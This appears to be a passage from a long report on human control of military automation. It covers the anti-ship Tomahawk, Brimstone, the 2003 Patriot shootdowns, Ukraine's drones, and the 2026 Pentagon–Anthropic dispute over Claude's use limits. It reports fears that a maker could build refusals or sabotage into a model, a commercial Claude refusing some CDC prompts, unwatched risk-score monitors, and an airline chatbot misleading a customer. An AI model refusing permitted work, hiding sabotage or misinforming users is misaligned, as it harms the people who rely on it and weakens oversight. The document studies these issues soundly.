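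McGrath also objected that the missile might find nothing. Modern missiles can cost more than a million dollars and he didn't have many, so he wanted to know that a target was there, however well the missile could search. "I may have to fight tomorrow," he said. When Scharre asked what he would most like in a future missile, he chose a datalink over autonomy. A datalink is a radio connection that lets the crew send the missile new information in flight. With one, the crew could steer the missile away from a tanker, or towards another target if the first had gone.

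This explains why officers didn't want to fire the missile better than it explains why the Navy retired it. Scharre relies on one officer's account, and either of two other reasons might have been enough to retire the missile. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 removed both the fleet that the missile was supposed to sink and the prospect of the all-out war in which firing it seemed acceptable. The Navy also had another use for the hardware and, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, converted the withdrawn missiles into a version that attacks targets on land.

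The Navy's later purchases are better evidence for McGrath's view. The Block IV land-attack Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link that lets operators redirect it in flight or use its sensors to check whether an earlier missile destroyed the target. The Navy has also been developing a new anti-ship Tomahawk and better communications for the whole Tomahawk family, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

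Some armed forces did buy fully autonomous weapons. Israel sold the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. It circles for more than two and a half hours and dives on any enemy radar it finds. The Harpy may have found buyers because a radar transmits, so a weapon can recognise it more easily than a tank that emits no signal. Even so, its successor, the Harop, has a link that lets a person choose the target.

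### A laser for Brimstone

Britain had to add human control to Brimstone, a missile it had already bought. Brimstone was conceived during the Cold War to destroy columns of Soviet tanks. The Royal Air Force (RAF) expected to lose aircraft and crews faster than it could replace them, so it wanted pilots to fire from a distance and turn away at once. The pilot enters a search area, the points where the missile should start and stop looking, and the distance at which it should destroy itself. The missile then scans the area with radar and compares the result with a stored library of targets to tell a tank from a truck. In trials in October 2005, the year Brimstone entered service, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets, according to Think Defence, a British website about military equipment.

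By then the RAF was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* points out that a school bus looks much like a pickup truck full of fighters on radar. The rules of engagement required a person to watch an attack until impact. Brimstone needed no guidance after launch, and this fire-and-forget design, which had won it the contract, now made it unusable. FlightGlobal reported in 2008 that the missile had posed a challenge to military planners ever since it entered service.

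In 2007 the RAF urgently requested a second seeker that follows a laser. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The operator can change the missile's course in flight by moving the laser. In a combined mode, the radar takes over near the end of the flight, which helps against fast vehicles but gives the operator less control during that part.

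Besides the rules of engagement, Think Defence gives another reason for the change: the RAF lacked a small, precise weapon for buildings and other unarmoured targets, since its Maverick missiles had very large warheads. Both needs came from the same kind of war. Brimstone's makers had suggested a laser-guided version in 2000, but the Ministry of Defence did not pay for that control until it owned an expensive missile that it could not fire under its own rules.

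Control was cheap to add. The new version cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original, and converting each missile cost between £35,000 and £45,000. The converted missiles had some early faults, though a minister told Parliament that the faults did not prevent their use. Flight International reported at the time that most of Britain's Brimstones still had the original seeker.

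The RAF flew the first operational mission with the new version in December 2008 and came to rely on it. In Libya in 2011, British crews fired more than 120, with a reported success rate of 98%, and at one point fewer than ten were left in the theatre. One missile destroyed a tank in a town alleyway without damaging the buildings around it. A RAND study of the campaign, quoted by Think Defence, attributes the low collateral damage to the small size of the missile and its warhead, so the operator shouldn't get all the credit.

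Crews still used the radar-only mode where it suited the target. On 15 September 2011, two aircraft fired 22 radar-guided missiles, 12 of them in one salvo, at a large group of armoured vehicles near the Libyan town of Sebha. This was the mode's first use in combat, and observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. People had chosen the group of vehicles, and the missiles selected which vehicle each would hit.

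Export sales are weaker evidence of the value of control. Spain decided in 2023 to fit a later Brimstone to its Typhoon fighters, and Germany followed in 2024, but by then the missile also had a new motor, a new warhead and a better autopilot. Britain chose an American missile for its Apache helicopters because it could get that one sooner. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, still lists fire-and-forget alongside the two laser modes. Customers who buy all three modes do not have to decide in advance how much control they will want, which is useful if they might fight both insurgents and tank columns.

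### How the Patriot crews approved the wrong targets

American crews of Patriot, an Army system that destroys aircraft and missiles, already had a human approval step in 2003, but it did not save the aircraft they shot down. In manual mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews can choose different modes for different threats.

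In the first mistake, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the Patriot's own. The Tornado wasn't transmitting the signal that should have identified it as friendly, and the battery couldn't have read the signal anyway because nobody had loaded the codes. The crew had no reports of friendly aircraft nearby and only seconds to decide. They accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both men on board. Scharre writes that operational testing had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. The Army had not corrected the fault or taught operators about it.

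Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so the Army required manual approval for anti-radiation missiles and told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery on standby could track a target but could not shoot until someone made the launchers ready.

On 2 April 2003, another battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference from a neighbouring Patriot radar had probably created the false track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so it fired two missiles as soon as its launchers were ready. They searched for the ballistic missile with their own seekers but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was transmitting the correct identification signal, killing its pilot, Lieutenant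 Nathan White.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier skies, where mistaken identity is far more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what it did. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. A member of the team that investigated the shootings later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

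Hawley's explanation is that people are bad at supervising machines. The Army general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is an extreme case of Bainbridge's irony of automation, because operators who have had almost nothing to do must suddenly understand in detail how the computer reached its conclusion. Before the war, crews trained largely through rote drills, and the Army encouraged them to trust the system without question. Official policy required human control, but in Hawley's experience decision makers thought "a warm body" at the controls met this requirement. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated weapon, and he was no longer sure what training would be adequate.

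Patriot's history suggests that experience of war doesn't reliably teach commanders how far to trust a machine. The system's automatic mode shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, though there were stories of near misses. The Army took this as proof that the system worked, then reduced both the training and the experience level of its crews. In another war in 2003, the same trust led to the deaths of three allied airmen.

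After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get approval, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Patriots had successfully engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces, but the Air Force still preferred having no Patriot to having one it could not trust near its aircraft. Luckily for the Air Force, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

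The Army added oversight to the firing decision, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Crews in tests still made similar mistakes when something unexpected happened. The Army had mostly avoided improvements that required more time and more experienced people. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

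### How much damage before someone can stop it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, offers a way to compare these weapons. Operational risk combines the chance that a weapon stops doing what its operator intended with the damage it does before someone can correct it or it stops by itself. That damage, which Scharre calls the weapon's damage potential, depends on the harm from each mistaken attack, the speed of the attacks, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's range and the time a person needs to intervene. Someone who approves each attack may not prevent the first mistake but can refuse to approve a second.

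Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy searches for more than two hours. Each can hit only one thing, but the Harpy has many more chances to find the wrong one. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles would be even more dangerous, because it could repeat a mistake until it ran out of missiles.

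A rough formula, written for this text, shows how these factors combine:

number of wrong attacks = *N* × the smaller of *M* and *v* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of weapons with the same fault, *M* the number of shots each one carries, *v* the number of attacks each makes per minute, and *T* the minutes until somebody stops them. Suppose an army has 50 drones with four missiles each, and a software update makes them mistake friendly trucks for enemy ones. Each drone attacks every five minutes, and headquarters needs half an hour to understand the problem and recall them. Each drone has time for six attacks but only four missiles, so the army loses 200 trucks. If headquarters could stop the drones after five minutes, it would lose about 50. If a person had to approve each attack, it might lose one or two, but only if that person could recognise a friendly truck that the computer had labelled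 hostile, and the Patriot crews could not recognise the Tornado.

Software differs from soldiers most clearly in the first term, *N*. Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. The earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile treated errors as separate events. But a fault shared by an entire fleet can make the loss from one error enormous without making errors more common, so a good average score in testing gives little reassurance.

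When a weapon hits friendly forces, its owner bears nearly the whole loss, so armies have a strong selfish reason to control this risk. The Air Force acted on it within days. Harm to civilians is partly an externality, but Britain's rules of engagement made the RAF responsible for the risk of hitting a school bus, so it paid for a laser.

### What officers say they would trust

These cases involve few commanders, and Samotin (2026) notes that evidence on how armed forces interact with AI remains limited. In one of the few experiments on serving officers, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges in October 2023 (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). Many of them had been to war and made decisions about drones, and future generals and admirals will come from their ranks.

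Lushenko randomly assigned each officer one of five descriptions of a military AI system. Four of them differed in whether the system made decisions on the battlefield or about overall strategy, and in whether a human or a machine oversaw it. The fifth omitted these details and served as a baseline. The officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

Officers trusted strategic AI under machine oversight 18.8% less than the baseline system, and strategic AI under human oversight 10.5% less. Human oversight thus eliminated almost half of the drop in trust, though officers still preferred the baseline system, which they knew less about. Support for strategic AI under machine oversight also fell, by 18.3%.

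On the battlefield, by contrast, officers supported AI under machine oversight more than any of the other three types, and they supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which senior American leaders regard as the key to beating a powerful enemy. He suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that goes against their own preferences. Those who believed that foreign adoption of AI forced the United States to follow also tended to trust it more. Individual officers seem to respond to the speed-pressure argument, and can want their side to have a weapon they dislike. However, the sample was not representative of the armed forces, and officers risked nothing by answering a questionnaire.

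Those percentages come from Lushenko's 2023 article. He ran a separate experiment in the same month at the same two colleges, and published it in an academic journal in January 2026 as *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). It used a conjoint design, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, his plainer account of an experiment of this kind, describes nine features, covering how armed forces use a system, what results it achieves and who oversees it. In the journal article, officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions if it left some control to humans, and also if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise or came under international regulation. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

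Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a stronger case for keeping people in charge in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). He describes a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He gave permission to fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians and soldiers have to judge what people intend.

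Ramos's story is odd support for this conclusion, since a human made the mistake despite having elite troops and constant air support. Ramos admits that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between his sources. That is a good argument for letting a machine check a person, but it doesn't settle who should make the final decision. His distinction between simple and cluttered surroundings is more persuasive. It fits both the radar-guided salvo against massed armour in Libya and the refusal to use the same mode in Afghanistan. But the ocean is less simple than he assumes, because it also contains merchant ships, which were what worried McGrath.

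### Jamming in Ukraine

McGrath wanted a datalink more than anything else, but in Ukraine datalinks often fail because both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. A drone with no autonomy is then likely to miss or crash.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human pilot hits the target in 80% of attacks when the link works, while a drone that guides itself hits in only 50%. If the enemy breaks the link in three attacks out of four, the piloted drone hits in only 20%. The self-guiding drone hits more often whenever the link survives in fewer than 62.5% of attacks. Its owner cannot steer it after launch but has a better idea of what it will achieve. In most of the earlier cases, a commander who wanted a predictable weapon also wanted one he could steer, but jamming forces him to choose between the two.

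Other objections to autonomy are also weaker in this war. Small attack drones cost hundreds of dollars rather than a million, so a commander can afford to waste some. Many civilians have left the areas nearest the front, so a drone that picks the wrong target is less likely to hit them. Drones could still hit friendly troops, especially because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

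Britain sent some original Brimstone missiles to Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian forces fired them from adapted trucks. The Armourer's Bench, a website about weapons history, identified fragments found that May as the first, fire-and-forget version, with parts made in 2001. Britain supplied missiles with the laser mode later in the year. British rules had made this earlier version unusable in Afghanistan, but it was acceptable against a Russian armoured force, which was much closer to the enemy its designers had in mind.

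Lushenko wrote in 2023 that lethal autonomous weapons had already appeared in Ukraine, but that term can cover two very different arrangements. In final-approach guidance, a pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed. Software then tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming may be strong and hills or buildings can block a low-flying drone's signal. The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack in the last few seconds. In machine selection, the drone flies to an area, searches it and selects a target without human input, as the anti-ship Tomahawk did.

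The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both fielded final-approach guidance. In 2025, the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. There is less evidence of drones selecting their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that Russia was using the V2U, a drone that could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone carried a computer powerful enough to do this, but they cannot easily tell how often the computer, rather than a person, picked the target. The agency's statement is therefore better evidence of what the V2U can do than of how Russia normally uses it.

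Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. From 2024 both armies used drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them as they fly. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot has the connection McGrath asked for and keeps a clear picture until impact. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Both armies accepted these drawbacks to keep a pilot in control. They did so for military reasons, because a pilot who can see the target is good at hitting it.

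Target selection by machine is also easiest to tolerate in small attack drones. Each has one warhead and a short flight, so a faulty drone can make at most one wrong attack. A large drone that patrols for a day with several missiles could do much more damage, even if it runs the same software. Scharre expects commanders to find such drones more tempting than the old Tomahawk, because a drone that finds nothing can return and search again. That removes McGrath's worry about waste but not his worry about merchant ships, which grows with every extra hour of searching.

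## The Pentagon's contract terms for AI models

A customer's control over a large AI model depends on testing the model and on the terms of the contract. A navy can order a missile with a datalink that lets it redirect the missile in flight, but there is no equivalent part for a large AI model. A private company trains the model, knows its faults better than the customer does and usually attaches rules about its use.

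On 5 June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which sets out the terms that American national security agencies should demand. All the AI they adopt must be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A model that picks out vehicles in drone video, for example, is reliable if it does so under the conditions it was bought for, and robust if it still works in snow or smoke that its designers didn't plan for. It is steerable if its owner can set it to look for missile launchers and ignore trucks, and controllable if someone can notice that it is labelling ambulances as launchers and correct it.

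None of this requires a person to approve each action. The memorandum criticises America's competitors for paying little regard to "appropriate human oversight", but it calls for US agencies to have predictable systems that they can correct, and it holds commanders responsible for how they use those systems.

Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies that sell office software can usually cut off a customer who breaks their rules, but a company that sells to the Pentagon must give up that power, so only the government can shut the system down. One drawback is that a company that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery needs permission to fix it.

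As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers, which makes any one supplier easier to drop.

This is good evidence for the counterclaim, since the largest military buyer in the world has put controllability into its purchasing rules. But a requirement is easy to write, and the memorandum left the test methods for officials to propose by early October. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the Biden administration had sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump's approach brings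 the testing in-house. The agency that wants a model quickly may now also decide whether it is good enough. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

When Trump issued the memorandum, his administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over who could limit the military's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but she presents most of the facts below as undisputed.

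American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work while those two limits were in force.

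That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

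Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, on the ground that the company was essential to national security.

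Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to the military. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him a new contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

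Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the first statute. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label under the second statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

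On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Could the maker interfere?

The Pentagon's case rests on what a supplier might do during a war. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because an officer under missile attack can't be expected to call a software company.

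Anthropic answered that it had no means of interfering. Once it delivers a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The two limits were only written terms. The government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account and, according to the California court, retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

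The replacement remains a concern. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised, Huamani reports. Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it, since nobody can try every prompt. A maker's choices have also hindered a government user before. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

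However, any AI company could hide something in its next model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody fully understands, which left distrust of Anthropic as the remaining reason for the label. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the three judges at the Washington hearing suggested that this distrust and the unpredictability of AI were enough to justify the label. A company that has publicly refused some kinds of work does have a motive to build the refusal into its product. But Anthropic announced its objections and offered to help install a competitor, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

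Lin thought the government's behaviour didn't fit its stated fear of sabotage. The government had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after calling the company a threat, and later discussed working with it on a newer model, Mythos. This behaviour is partly defensible, because a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts and need six months to replace it. It is harder to explain why a buyer that feared sabotage would seek new work with the same supplier.

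Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, makes a more modest argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounting.

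### Commander, maker and public

The term "controllable" doesn't specify who has control. A commander wants a system that does what he intends and stops when he tells it to. The maker may want a say in how people use its product. The public has an interest in keeping both within limits set by Congress and the courts.

Military buyers will pay for features that give the commander control, as the RAF did when it added a laser to Brimstone, but they regard control by the maker as a defect. It threatens the "always" half of the always/never problem, the requirement that a weapon always work when ordered to. To the Pentagon, Anthropic's limits looked like a permissive action link, the code lock on a nuclear weapon, with Anthropic holding the code. In fact, the company had no such lock and relied on the customer to keep a promise.

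If Amodei was right that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, the government's own requirement for reliable AI also rules out that use, so Anthropic's limit took no permitted option away from the commander. Buyers also benefit when a supplier admits what its product does badly. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have been better off if someone had told them that their computer could misclassify a friendly jet as a missile. On autonomous warfare, Anthropic and the Pentagon mostly disagreed about who should decide when the model was good enough.

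Surveillance is different, because better technology makes the problem worse. If an agency uses AI to watch Americans on a large scale, the harm falls on the people it watches. That is an externality, so the agency has no selfish reason to pay for a limit, and a model that does the job reliably satisfies every technical requirement in the memorandum. (The memorandum does separately forbid unlawful surveillance.)

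Competition between suppliers weakened Anthropic's position. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, a potential loss that other companies will notice even if they think the label was illegal. In seeking a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

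A very capable model seems to give its maker more protection. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos despite the president's order. Breaking Defense, a military news site, read the June memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, with a waiver that covered Mythos. If that reading is right, the government tolerated a supplier it had called a security risk because it wanted the product. Such demand gives a developer some bargaining power, but only while no competitor sells an equally good model, and it does not reward the developer for having limits.

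The government replies that it represents the public because voters elect the president, whereas nobody elected Amodei, who himself wrote that military decisions belong to the department rather than to private companies. This is a serious argument, and "any lawful use" sounds like a promise to obey the public's laws, but someone has to decide what is lawful. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody has settled whether that should be the AI company, the executive branch's own lawyers, the courts or Congress. In practice the executive branch decides first, often in secret, and a court can correct it only if someone finds out and sues. Congress took a step towards setting its own limits in July 2026, when a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the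 panel's vote did not make them law.

### What the Pentagon's own rule requires

The Pentagon already had a rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban these weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, even if the weapon then picks the target. The anti-ship Tomahawk that McGrath didn't want to fire could have met this standard in the right circumstances.

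Most of the directive deals with predictability and stopping. The services must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base from sudden attack are exempt.

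Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore stricter than Pentagon policy, which permits such weapons after review. It was also harder to remove, because the secretary can rewrite a directive at will, while changing a contract requires both sides to agree. This helps explain why Anthropic wanted its limits in the contract even though the Pentagon had its own rules, and why Hegseth objected.

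The June memorandum ordered Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. It is unclear whether he issued the update or what a new version would contain. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which could mean stricter or looser rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants a modest update and complains that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because the definition determines which weapons get a senior review.

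### Who watches the system after delivery

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI" said that trustworthy systems would overcome people's hesitation and so speed up adoption. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the term's meaning has changed. Under Hegseth's January strategy, Responsible AI, which referred to the department's checks on its own systems, now also means using models without their makers' restrictions on lawful military uses.

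The watchdog asked ten officials about ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally. This is reassuring if anything, because a team that finds no risks probably hasn't looked for them. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

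The ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also non-binding guidance. But the answers about monitoring matter most, because a project without a monitoring plan will struggle to meet the June memorandum's requirement for controllability, however good the model is.

The Pentagon's terms for suppliers make its own monitoring more important. The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. This keeps a private company from reading secret work, as a military customer would want, but it also means that nobody will look at the scores if the Pentagon does not. The division that promotes responsible AI across the department had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.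 The department told the watchdog it was unlikely to fill the rest. It later agreed with a recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October, NPR reported.

The Pentagon fought in two courts to keep a supplier from limiting its AI, and left seven posts empty in the office that helps its own staff supervise that AI. Ten salaries are a trivial expense for the Pentagon, far smaller in proportion than the $23.4 million Kennedy spent on nuclear locks.

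### Targeting at speed

The 2026 campaign against Iran drew criticism that AI was helping American forces choose targets faster than people could check them. Directive 3000.09 does little to address this problem because it governs weapons and sets no minimum time for an officer to review a target that software has recommended. Software such as Maven finds objects in images and passes them to analysts, a person approves the target, and a separate weapon carries out the strike, so a human has formally made the decision.

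Speed does not prove that the checks were poor, because a machine that sorts through the images could leave officers more time for difficult cases. To judge the checks, an outsider would need to know how many recommendations the officers rejected and how many of the approved targets were wrong. The armed forces rarely publish either figure.

Careful checking may also cause less delay than commanders expect. In a hypothetical case, a military has 1,000 targets to review in one day. At twenty seconds each, the pace reported from one recent conflict, one officer could approve them all in less than six hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large military has that many officers. If the targets are buildings, the officers can work in parallel before the aircraft take off, so the review adds to wages but causes hardly any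 delay. The speed-pressure argument justifies a quick look at a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but not at a building.

Extra officers help only if at least one of them can check the machine's label against another source, such as a recent map that shows a school. If all 63 see only the same image with the same label, automation bias may lead them to repeat the same mistake.

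### A command for drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin work by 1 October.

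The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack cost. The mission statement covers scale, cost and adaptation but not control. That omission is weak evidence that the command will neglect control, since mission statements don't usually include testing rules and Directive 3000.09 will apply to its weapons too. But the statement does suggest that Hegseth will probably judge the first commander on scale, cost and adaptation.

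A single headquarters could make drones easier to control. It could require every supplier to fit the same recall signal, and it would know whom to call when a fleet malfunctioned, so someone could stop it sooner. But if it also bought one design in huge numbers, a bad software update could affect the whole fleet. The headquarters would reduce the danger only if it standardised the recall signal before the software.

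Congress must approve a new command of this kind, and the project's leaders plan to consult members of Congress by the end of December about what powers the command should have. They wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate powers he already holds.

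## Liability, insurance and human review in business

Customers hurt by a company's AI can often sue the company, whereas people hurt by a military mistake can seldom sue the army that made it. A successful claim raises *s*, the share of the loss that the buyer of an AI system bears in the earlier rule for human review. A company may then pay for human review that it would have skipped if strangers had borne the loss.

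The incentive can weaken at several steps. After an AI system makes an error, someone has to notice it, work out which company is responsible and make a claim. If only one victim in ten claims, a company that loses every case still pays for only a tenth of the harm. A court then puts a value on the harm. The company's insurer may pay part of the bill, then raise the premium or ask for better checks before it renews the policy. Finally, someone inside the company has to change the procedure.

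### What one wrong answer cost Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares offered after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

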